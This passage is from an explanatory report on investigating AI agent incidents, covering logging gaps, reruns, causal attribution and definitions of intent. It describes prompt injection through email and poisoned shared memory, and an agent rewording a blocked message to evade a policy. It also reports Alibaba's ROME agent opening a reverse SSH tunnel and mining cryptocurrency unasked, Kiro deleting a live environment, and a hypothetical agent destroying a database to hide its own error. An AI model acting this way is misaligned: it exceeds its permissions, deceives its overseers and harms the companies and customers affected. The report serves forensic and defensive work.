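OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact input that the model received at each step. That input combined standing instructions, memory files, the conversation so far and a list of tools, and some of these may have changed since. The session index sometimes lists the files that the program loaded, but the list can be missing or cover only the latest state. Investigators can fill some of the gaps from other records. The last dated backup of `openclaw.json` from before the incident shows roughly which settings applied. If the agent read or edited a memory file with its own tools, the transcript may contain the older text.

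Long conversations create another gap, because OpenClaw replaces earlier messages with a summary when the model's input grows too large. The transcript marks where this happened. An instruction such as "never send customer names" could still be on disk even though the summary omitted it and it was no longer in the model's input.

The record of the model's reasoning is also incomplete. OpenClaw stores whatever the model's provider sends, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries and encrypted data instead of the full text. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but even a full reasoning trace may omit what drove the model's choice.

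### Why repeating the request may not repeat the export

Investigators can give the assistant the same request again to see whether it exports the table, but it may not act the same way twice. Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically each time, even after holding constant every setting they could control. When they asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or edit `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of tasks that it checks periodically, so the same request could leave different files behind.

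They identify three sources of this nondeterminism. A model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can lead to different reasoning and tool calls. The input also varies because OpenClaw assembles it from memory and workspace files that change over time. Outside services change too, so by the time of the test, the inbox may have new mail and the database may have new rows.

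Investigators can reduce the randomness of the model's choices by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable next word or part of a word, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models still give varying answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it gives the changing load on the server as the main reason. A busy server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) also lists hardware differences as a cause.

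*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much outputs varied in two small, older models. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. Many of these differences may be harmless rewording, but in an agent, one changed word can alter a tool call, so that every later step starts from different input.

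Investigators can remove some of the variation between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so that only the model could cause a difference. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a model on a local machine will reproduce its output exactly if it handles one request at a time and starts from a fixed seed, the number that determines its random choices. For hosted models, the paper's replay tool reports how often the repeated actions match the recorded ones.

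*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, proposes storing the seed, the sampling settings, the model version and every tool response, so that a replay can use the recorded responses instead of live services. The paper acknowledges that replay may not work if a provider changes a hosted model without notice.

One harmless re-run is therefore weak evidence about the original export. If the assistant sent the full table in 30% of runs, five re-runs would all be harmless about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

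Across Gruber and Hilgert's runs, the configuration files, credential stores, folder layout and pattern in which OpenClaw created files stayed the same. The reasoning traces, the sequence of tool calls and the memories that the agent wrote all varied. An investigator can therefore use a test installation to learn where evidence is stored and in what format, but a difference between the test transcript and the original isn't a sign that someone altered the original.

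### Which records each kind of cause requires

Records are useful only if they can separate one explanation from another. The framework of Ezell and colleagues links each of its three kinds of cause to the information that would reveal it:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Information needed | Question in the sales case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the code around the model | System documentation, change logs, logs from each software component | Did an update weaken the filter on incoming email? |
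| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | User prompts, material the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors | Did the partner's email contain an instruction, and why could the assistant read the whole table? |
| Cognitive errors | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Reasoning traces, model responses and actions | Did the assistant take "figures" to mean every record? |

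Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean observable faults in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

Their analysis of EchoLeak, an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much outsiders can learn about an incident without these records. Public information established that a malicious email had reached the agent and that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the email or the disclosure of data. It didn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labelling of untrusted text might fix the first fault but do little about the second. To determine which fault occurred and whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the change log for the defences.

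Ezell and colleagues designed the framework to explain agents' failures, and its list of factors does not include a user who deliberately orders the harm. An investigator has to add that possibility to the list and can look for evidence of such an order in the user's prompt.

### What incident reports ask for

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. According to Ezell and colleagues, they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. Developers have such records for their own systems but little incentive to publish what they find. Regulators can demand the records, but not all have the expertise to analyse agents.

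Official and proposed reporting forms also differ in what they ask. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared three:

- The European Commission asks for product identifiers, software versions, what went wrong and the likely cause. It leaves definitive root causes to a final report.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposes more technical documentation, such as the developer's published descriptions of the model and system.
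- The OECD asks how the system was in use and how autonomous it was. It also asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has categories for intentional misuse, human error and overreliance.

The OECD's form comes closest to distinguishing a malicious employee from a careless one, but a ticked category records only the reporter's conclusion, which nobody can check without the underlying logs. The causes section of the Commission's draft form, *Reporting Template* (2025), has free-text boxes for the provider's preliminary findings and possible root causes. The Commission later issued a separate template for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). That template follows the EU's code of practice for such models. The third draft of the code, which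 Ezell and colleagues examined, called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis but didn't explain how to conduct the analysis.

Many agent incidents would never be reported on these forms. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the duty to report falls on providers of high-risk systems and is due to apply from August 2026. The sales leak might involve a breach of fundamental rights, but Article 73 would apply only if the assistant counted as high-risk. California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of "critical safety incidents", including a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.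 The sales company would probably have to rely on its own records.

### What to record before an incident

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, no number of other records can show whether the agent complied. For example, if the sales company requires a manager's approval for exports but doesn't log approvals, investigators can't tell from its logs whether this export was approved, however many tool calls it recorded.

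Failed attempts are also useful evidence. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the final email, investigators can't tell whether it was an ordinary message, was rewritten and approved in this way, or was reworded to get around the block.

The gaps in OpenClaw's files and the requirements of these frameworks suggest a minimum record:

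- the full input to the model at each step, with the source of every part (user, memory, email, web page or another agent)
- the model's output, including any reasoning that the provider supplies
- each tool call with its complete arguments, result, time and identifier, plus the table that links identifiers to records
- the person, schedule or parent agent that started each run
- blocked attempts, retries and approvals, including what the approver saw
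- the permissions, settings, software version and model version in force at the time

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging for such records and that deployers adapt it to their use and protect it from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

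The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. Sardianos and colleagues propose separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. Under their proposal, an ordinary trace without these protections could support only hypotheses. Investigators would need a protected record and replays to make a claim about causes, and they would also need independent records from another organisation to name a responsible party. This is a strict standard for workplace investigations. A company can reasonably correct a bad setting based on an ordinary transcript, but it should want better evidence before it dismisses someone.

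Basic logging probably adds too little delay to justify skipping it. Nian and colleagues report that a program which checks each tool call and writes a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, though their figure covers only tool calls. Sardianos and colleagues have published a design for fuller logging but no working system, and they leave open whether companies could afford it at scale.

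Investigators have few ways to make up for a record that nobody kept. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24% accurate. The company also has to install the method before the incident, and the method can't recover a missing record of a tool call or approval.

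### The privacy cost

A record this complete is sensitive. In the sales case, the log would include the result of the database query, which is a second copy of the 4,000 customer records. It would also contain the partner's emails and everything the employee had typed to the assistant, so someone who stole the log could get more than the original leak disclosed. Companies can replace names with pseudonyms or combine data from many people, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers still recovered sensitive information.

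Deleting records sooner reduces the risk, but it may destroy the evidence before anyone notices the harm. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend a limited initial storage period that developers can extend for an investigation, with longer storage for agents that handle risky tasks such as financial decisions. Sardianos and colleagues consider even the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs short, because intruders can stay undetected for a long time and lawsuits can take even longer.

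They suggest keeping hashes longer than the contents. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The sales company could delete a transcript after six months and keep its hash for years. If the employee or the model's provider later produced a copy, the company could check that it matched the original. But nobody can reconstruct a transcript from its hash. The company should therefore suspend routine deletion as soon as an alert comes in, and ask the provider to do the same.

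## Was the agent hijacked, misconfigured or acting unasked?

An investigator can't tell from the transcript alone whether the employee's request or the partner's email led the assistant to query the customer table. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader who labels a finished transcript can't separate the cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it. To find the cause, the investigator has to change the suspected one, run the agent again and see whether it acts differently.

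### Changing one input at a time

For a removal test, the investigator rebuilds the assistant's state just before the query, with the same instructions, memory, inbox and tools. Simulated mail and database services replace the real ones, so that no records leave the company a second time. The investigator then runs the assistant many times with the partner's original email and equally often with a harmless version, and compares how often it exports the whole table:

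effect = P(export | original email) − P(export | harmless email)

Suppose the assistant exports the table in 14 of 20 runs with the original email and in 1 of 20 with the harmless one. The estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.87. With only five runs for each email, 3 exports with the original and 1 with the harmless one would give an effect of 0.40 and an interval from about −0.15 to 0.95, so the email might have made no difference.

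He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, compare two such probabilities on a logarithmic scale:

control effect = log P(call | original material) − log P(call | material with its commands weakened)

For the 14 and 1 exports above, this gives ln(0.70/0.05) ≈ 2.6. A rise from 0.1% to 1.4% would give the same value, although the plain difference would be only 1.3 percentage points. The logarithm is useful for rare actions, but an investigator should report the plain difference too.

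Deleting the partner's whole email would also delete the partner's address and the legitimate part of the message, so the assistant might send nothing, regardless of what had prompted the export. It is better to replace only the suspected instruction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change: correcting an error in the history, attributing the same text to a different source, substituting harmless text of the same length, and inserting an error where there was none. Keeping the length the same helps ensure that the assistant doesn't act differently simply because its input is shorter. Changing the source can also affect behavior. In one experiment they cite, moving a wrong claim between the model's own reasoning and outside text changed the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

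Each explanation of the sales leak suggests a different change:

| Change | Explanation under test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the suspected instruction in the partner's email | Hijacked agent | Exports of the full table become much rarer |
| Reword the request as "send the sales total" | An order or an ambiguous request | Exports become much rarer |
| Remove a stored note about the partner | Outdated or planted memory | Exports become much rarer |
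| Limit the assistant to one customer account | Misconfigured access | The export fails, though the assistant may still attempt it |
| Use another model with the same inputs | A tendency of this model | Exports become much rarer with the other model |

An investigator who suspects that the agent acted unasked has no single input to remove as a test. They reach that explanation by elimination, if the exports continue after every suspicious input is gone and no faulty setting accounts for them. The conclusion could be wrong if they missed an input. Substituting another model helps. *Causal Agent Replay* supports that change and four others: sampling a decision again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result and editing the history.

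### Copies that agree with each other but not with the original

The test assumes that the rebuilt assistant is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They restored each state five times and compared the copies with the original run, which had continued without interruption.

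The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the continued run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The environment generated tool failures from a stream of random numbers, and the snapshots hadn't saved the original's position in that stream. When the snapshots also saved that position, all the differences disappeared.

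Agreement among re-runs is therefore poor evidence that they reproduce the incident. An investigator should also run the assistant with nothing changed and compare the result with the original transcript, step by step. The final scores in this experiment never differed, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. The replay tool in *Causal Agent Replay* can report how often actions match, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper gives no such figure, and they found none published for any comparable method.

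Editing the history can also create a situation that never existed. If the assistant had already written `customers.csv` to disk because of the partner's email, replacing the email would leave the file in place, and the assistant might then send the file because it was there. The investigator has to go back to a point before the email had any effect, or restore the files as well.

### Two causes at once

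Testing inputs one at a time can clear two guilty inputs or blame each of two inputs for the whole harm. Suppose that a planted instruction in the partner's email and an old note in the assistant's memory both call for the full table. If either is enough, removing one changes nothing, because the other still produces the export. If the assistant acts only when the email and the note agree, removing either one stops the export, and each seems fully responsible. The investigator can tell these situations apart by running all four combinations. The percentages here are invented:

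| Inputs present | Exports if either is enough | Exports if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Email only | 80% | 0% |
| Memory note only | 80% | 0% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

*Causal Agent Replay* divides responsibility among interacting steps using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The method adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the probability of harm. If both inputs are necessary, the one added second raises the probability by the full 80 points, so each gets 40 on average. In an artificial test where harm required two faulty steps, the method assigned them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

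But the shares would also be 40 points each if either input alone were enough, because whichever came first would then add all 80. Deleting the planted instruction stops the leak only if both inputs are necessary, so an investigator should report how often the harm occurred under each combination, as well as the shares. With ten suspicious inputs, testing all 1,024 combinations 20 times each would take 20,480 runs, so the tool samples some of the possible orders instead.

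### The step that decided and the step that acted

The email that sent the customer records outside the company was the last of four tool calls, and the decision to share the whole table probably came earlier. To find that decision, *Causal Agent Replay* goes back to one step, reruns the model on the same input, and continues the run from there. If almost every rerun still ends in the same harm, the decision was made before that step.

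Repeating an early step, such as the inbox search, also repeats later decisions, such as querying the table, so the outcome may change even if the early step was irrelevant. The tool therefore picks the latest step at which repeating the decision still clearly changes the outcome. If repeating the database query prevents the leak in 40% of runs, but repeating the file write or the email almost never does, the query was the decisive step. The investigator can then test which input led to the query.

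*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser standard. A language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any one of them would have prevented the failure. In the sales example, the assistant could have stopped at any of the four calls to ask which figures the employee meant, so all four would count as responsible. This standard is useful for finding places to add a safeguard, but less useful for determining what caused the leak.

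### Influence and permission

AttriGuard, a defence built by He and colleagues, runs a removal test before each tool call to separate calls that the user's task supports from calls driven by outside material. It keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed and rewrites what the agent has read, turning commands into descriptions while preserving the facts. An instruction to send a report, for example, becomes a statement that the text contains such an instruction. The agent then chooses its next step again. AttriGuard allows the original call if the agent makes an equivalent one, and otherwise blocks it as a probable prompt injection. When the two calls use the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original fits the user's task.

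The researchers tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with 92 user tasks and 882 attack cases after exclusions. AttriGuard stopped nearly all the standard attacks. Without it, those attacks succeeded in 16.9% of cases on average against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. Attackers who knew about the defence and had 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama. The corresponding rates for the other defences tested ranged from 24.6% to 82.0%.

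Random variation still caused false alarms. On travel tasks, which could require up to 18 tool calls, Llama completed about 20 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks with AttriGuard running, because it often chose a different call the second time by chance. The researchers also left out cases in which the user had let outside material decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list that an attacker could edit. If the employee had told the assistant to do whatever the partner's email asked, tracing the export to its source would not have settled who was responsible.

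Blocking attacks is not the same as identifying causes. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up with a tool, and the tool's answer will strongly influence the transfer, but the transfer is still exactly what the user wanted. A prompt injection that redirects the money to Mallory also works through a tool's answer.

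They built 24 cases in which the action stayed the same and one necessary value came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. Their score compared how much the user's request supported an action with how much outside text did. Getting the value from the tool instead of the user made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A cutoff that flagged no authorised actions missed 75.0% of the unauthorised ones with one model and 62.5% with the other.

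In repeated trials on the same cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorised calls more often reappeared unchanged in the second run and so passed without further review. AttriGuard's decision on a single call is therefore not reliable evidence of whether that call was authorised. It can evidently still reduce harm. In a separate live test on 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, it cut a chosen unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%.

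The sales assistant needed the partner's email to learn where to send the figures, so even if the email strongly influenced the assistant, that would not prove the partner hijacked it. The investigator has to establish separately what the employee authorised, and check whether the influential part of the email supplied a detail or changed the task.

### How often do automated methods name the wrong cause?

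Rerunning every suspicious transcript dozens of times is slow, so researchers have built methods that estimate the cause from the record alone. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, note that one action can have several sources. The assistant may query the database because of the employee's request, but take the address it writes to from an old email. Their method therefore takes a specific question along with the transcript, and returns the source and the steps that connect it to the action.

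One study collected 1,396 questions about recorded runs, covering which policy was behind an action, where a value such as an address came from, how an earlier failure spread, and what caused unsafe behaviour. Three small language models rank the parts of the transcript by how much each part affects the model's preference for the recorded action over an alternative, and by how closely its wording matches the question. If the three disagree about the source, another model chooses among their top candidates.

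On 1,041 test questions, this system named the wrong source 35.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that simply read the transcript, was wrong 39.6% of the time. The averages hide large differences between questions:

| Question | Wrong source, Liu and colleagues' system | Wrong source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the unsafe behaviour come from? | 5.2% | 1.2% |
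| Which policy governed the action? | 14.1% | 45.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to this? | 58.4% | 77.8% |
| Where did this value come from? | 63.5% | 32.3% |

The low error rates for unsafe behaviour are encouraging for hijacking cases, but those questions all came from AgentDojo, where researchers had planted the attacks, and real attacks may be harder to spot. In questions about values, the system's usual mistake was to pick a later mention of the value instead of its first appearance. An investigator could make the same mistake by blaming the file the assistant attached when the wrong address had come from an earlier message.

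Some questions may not have one correct answer. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the items because another source was also plausible, then agreed on a reference answer through discussion. Liu and colleagues also say that their method traces the visible record and doesn't establish what happened inside the model.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested a cheaper form of removal on 1,349 recorded runs. It takes out one part of the transcript at a time and calculates how much less likely the recorded action becomes, without running the agent again:

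score(*c*) = [log P(*y* | full transcript) − log P(*y* | transcript without *c*)] / length of *y*

Here *c* is the part removed and *y* is the recorded action. The length of *y* is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The part with the highest score is the suspected cause.

Each run in the benchmark has one primary cause and, in some unsafe cases, a chain of supporting steps. Some runs also contain a distractor. In one example, an agent read a planted instruction, ignored it and finished the user's task. The primary cause in that run is the user's request, so an investigator who stopped on finding the planted text would blame the wrong party.

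The removal score ranked the correct cause first in 53.7% of runs. For unsafe actions, its accuracy fell from 85.2% when the cause came immediately before the action to 36.8% when other steps came between them. In ordinary tasks where the cause lay further back, its accuracy was 12.0%. A language model helped write the reference answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs allow other explanations.

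Liu and colleagues cite results in which some older methods did worse than guessing on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step at which a group of agents went wrong. Three methods that had GPT-4o read the log found the exact step in 13.5% to 16.6% of the automatically generated cases, while random guesses were right in 19.1%. Newer models probably do better, as Claude's results on the other benchmark suggest. Even so, with error rates of a third or more, these tools are suitable for choosing what to test first but not for deciding whom to blame.

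### A planted document mistaken for a faulty model

In the study of tampered memory by Ahad and colleagues, a simulated company used three agents to collect data, analyse it and write reports, all drawing on a shared store of documents. Someone had uploaded a document that looked like a compliance policy, and it led the agents to put forbidden customer or patient identifiers in their reports. The models were working as designed when they followed this apparent policy.

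The researchers applied the three methods from Who&When to 64 cases in which they had confirmed that the document caused the harm. The method that searches the log by repeatedly halving it attributed the harm to the model in every case. The method that reads the whole log at once attributed it to the model in 32 cases and to the memory in the other 32. The method that goes through the log step by step classified every case as ambiguous.

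They also prove that for any series of session logs produced with a poisoned memory, a misaligned model with a clean memory could have produced an identical series. Tests of the model alone therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, but an investigator can do so by changing the memory. The agents' reasoning can also provide a lead. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the trace cited the planted document as the authority for including the identifier.

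Their removal test removes stored documents one by one, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and runs the agents several times after each removal. It identified the planted document in 21 of 24 cases where the harm could be reproduced, and flagged no document in 14 harmless scenarios. In the three cases it missed, one of the models kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, because it had picked up the behaviour from medical vocabulary in earlier outputs, which were also in the shared memory. These failures are an example of redundant causes, since removing one source of the behaviour left another in place.

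The same overlap also makes the repair harder. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but recovery has to cover every place where the attack's influence could return. If the sales assistant had saved a summary of a planted note, deleting the note would leave the summary in place. The company should search for text derived from the note and repeat the test after the assistant has been back in use for a while.

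### Alibaba's ROME: from suspected intrusion to the agent

Developers at Alibaba trained ROME, an AI agent, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success. According to their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder, but abandoned both of these conventional explanations.

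The alerts kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs contained the tool calls that had started the traffic. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer send traffic back in. It had also used the training hardware for mining. According to the report, neither was in the task instructions.

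The matching times make it less likely that an intruder was working independently of the agent, since an independent intruder would have had no reason to be active only during its sessions. But an outsider could still have acted through the agent. For example, if the agent had installed a software package with a hidden mining program, the traffic would also have started while it was using tools. The logged commands are stronger evidence because they show the agent itself taking the steps that led to the traffic.

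The developers think the behaviour was a side effect of the agent's free use of tools during training. The timestamps and tool calls don't test that explanation. In a removal test, investigators could run the same tasks with the same access on an earlier version of the model that had received less of this training. If the earlier version never opened tunnels, the training would be a likely cause. If it opened them just as often, the investigators would have to look at the tasks, the tools or the original model.

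The team's first suspicion about outgoing traffic was also partly right, because the tunnel could work only if the network allowed the outbound connection. Tighter controls would have blocked that connection, though the agent might still have tried to make it.

### Amazon's Kiro: user error or the agent's choice?

Amazon and the press disagreed about what caused an interruption at its cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system. Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed.

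Amazon replied the same day in a statement titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It had also told the newspaper that AI tools were involved only by coincidence, that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems.

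The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. The deletion would have failed with narrower permissions, and the broad permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen a smaller repair. Both causes were necessary, as in the right-hand column of the table of combined causes, so naming only one is incomplete. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to stress the permissions, while the newspaper's account of the agent's decision came from unnamed sources.

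Amazon's claim of coincidence can still be tested. Investigators could give Kiro, other agents and experienced engineers the same task and permissions in a copy of the system. If Kiro deleted the environment in 6 of 20 attempts and the engineers never did, the choice of tool would have mattered. If all of them deleted it about equally often, Amazon would be right that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence.

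The published accounts leave out the engineer's request, any approvals and Kiro's session transcript. If the engineer approved a command that would clearly delete the environment, the case would look more like an order or a human mistake. If the engineer asked for a small fix and Kiro deleted the environment without approval, investigators would also need to explain why Kiro chose to do that. The public evidence wouldn't support calling Kiro a rogue agent in the strict sense in either case, because a faulty setting is part of the explanation.

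### What a wrong setting explains

Permissions determine which actions can succeed, but they don't usually explain why an agent chose a harmful action over the many harmless ones it was also permitted to take. Other settings can influence that choice. For example, an agent might have a standing instruction to rebuild any environment that fails a check, or a live system might be mislabeled as a test copy. If an agent deletes a live system because its configuration lists the system as disposable, it is acting on false information, and the misconfiguration explains both the choice and the damage.

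An investigator can separate these by correcting the setting and recording what the agent attempts, including any attempts that are blocked. Suppose the company limits the sales assistant to one customer account and repeats the original request 20 times. If the assistant still tries to export the full table in 14 runs and the database blocks it each time, the broad access explains why the leak succeeded but not why the assistant attempted the export. The investigator still has to find that cause, and the next attempt could succeed through another tool with broad access. If the attempts stop, the access influenced the assistant's choice, perhaps because a full export looked like the obvious way to get figures from its list of tools.

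## Did the agent mean to do it?

Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer database. Investigators run removal tests and find no planted instruction, and no faulty setting that led the agent to choose the deletion. Two explanations remain. The agent may have been freeing space, since the disk was nearly full and the deletion freed 200 gigabytes. Or it may have been hiding an error, since it had written wrong balances into the database an hour earlier and the deletion destroyed the evidence. The first would be a bad decision in the course of the agent's task and the second would be the act of a rogue agent, but the log contains the same command in both cases.

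A removal test shows which input led to an action. To establish intention, investigators need to know which of the effects the agent expected led it to act. Two formal accounts make this question precise enough to use in calculations and, under some assumptions, to test.

### What would have made the deletion pointless?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by the situations it considers possible, the probability it gives each, and a utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the agent values it. Under its definition, the agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and none had a higher expected utility (the average score, weighted by probability). An epileptic seizure doesn't count as intended, because the person had no alternative.

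To find out which effects the agent intended, they suppose that it had done something else but that certain effects had occurred anyway. An agent that performs action *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if *O* is part of a set *O′* for which

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed at the values that *a* would give it)

and no smaller part of *O′* meets this condition. EU is expected utility, and the maximum is over a reference set, meaning the alternatives *a′* that the investigator chooses for comparison. In other words, if those effects were going to happen anyway, some alternative would be at least as good, and the agent would have no further reason to do *a*.

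Suppose each version of the coding agent scores losing the records at −3. The disk-space agent scores free space at 10, and the hiding agent scores an undiscovered error at 10. The only alternative is to leave the database alone.

| What happens | Disk-space agent | Hiding agent |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes the database | 7 | 7 |
| It leaves the database alone | 0 | 0 |
| It leaves the database alone, but the space becomes free anyway | 10 | 0 |
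| It leaves the database alone, but the error stays hidden anyway | 0 | 10 |
| It leaves the database alone, but a fault makes every copy of the records unreadable | −3 | 7 |

The disk-space agent intended to free the space, because if the space had already been free, it would have done better to leave the database alone. It didn't intend to lose the records, because deleting the database would still have freed space if the records had already been lost some other way. The hiding agent intended both to hide the error and to destroy the records, because it hid the error by destroying them. Investigators can therefore check whether the agent also tried to destroy the backups. The hiding agent has a reason to do so, but the disk-space agent doesn't unless the backups are on the same disk.

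The result depends on which variables the investigator uses to describe the events. If the model of the disk-space case had a single variable for "records gone and space free", the agent would count as intending to lose the records. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the same effect with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one man, whose body will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends his death if one variable covers both.

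The explanation also depends on which alternative investigators compare the deletion with. Suppose the agent could have freed as much space by clearing a cache of temporary files. Freeing space explains why the agent deleted the database instead of doing nothing, but not why it chose the database over the cache.

### Intention tied to what the agent could change

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this account. In their first approximation, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if guaranteeing that another action also caused it would make the other action just as good. Their full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. An agent following policy π intends outcomes *O* if *O* is part of a set *Y* and there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

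E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π̂, with *Y* fixed at its values under π in the settings *W*]

where *U* is the agent's total utility and a setting is one way that chance events could turn out. The actual setting has to be in *W*, and both *Y* and *W* have to be as small as possible.

The settings in Ward and colleagues' definition deal with outcomes that would have happened anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends a particular result if it intends to affect the variable concerned and the result is the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that an agent could then intend a result beyond its influence. Their example is a recommendation algorithm rewarded for viewing time. Its best result is a viewer who falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. The older definition implies that the algorithm intends this result but not the viewing it does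 cause. Under the newer one, it intends only the viewing that depends on its choice. Likewise, if a nightly job would have freed the disk anyway, the coding agent did not intentionally free the space that night.

Neither account treats a foreseen side effect as intended. Ward and colleagues call this narrower sense direct intent and contrast it with indirect intent, which also includes almost certain side effects. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. By the wider standard, the disk-space agent intended to lose the records if it knew that no backup existed. A report on the deletion should state which standard it uses.

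Blame needs a separate calculation, because people can deserve blame for harm they didn't intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the degree of blameworthiness of action *a* for a harm φ, compared with an alternative *a′*, as

db = δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*

Here δ is how much more probable the harm is under *a* than under *a′*, or zero if it is less probable. The cost of an action is *c*, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less an alternative's cost lowers the degree. The overall degree is the highest value across all alternatives. If *N* is 10 and clearing the cache would certainly have saved the records but would have cost 2 units more than deleting the database, the degree is 1 × 8/10 = 0.8 for both the disk-space agent and the hiding agent.

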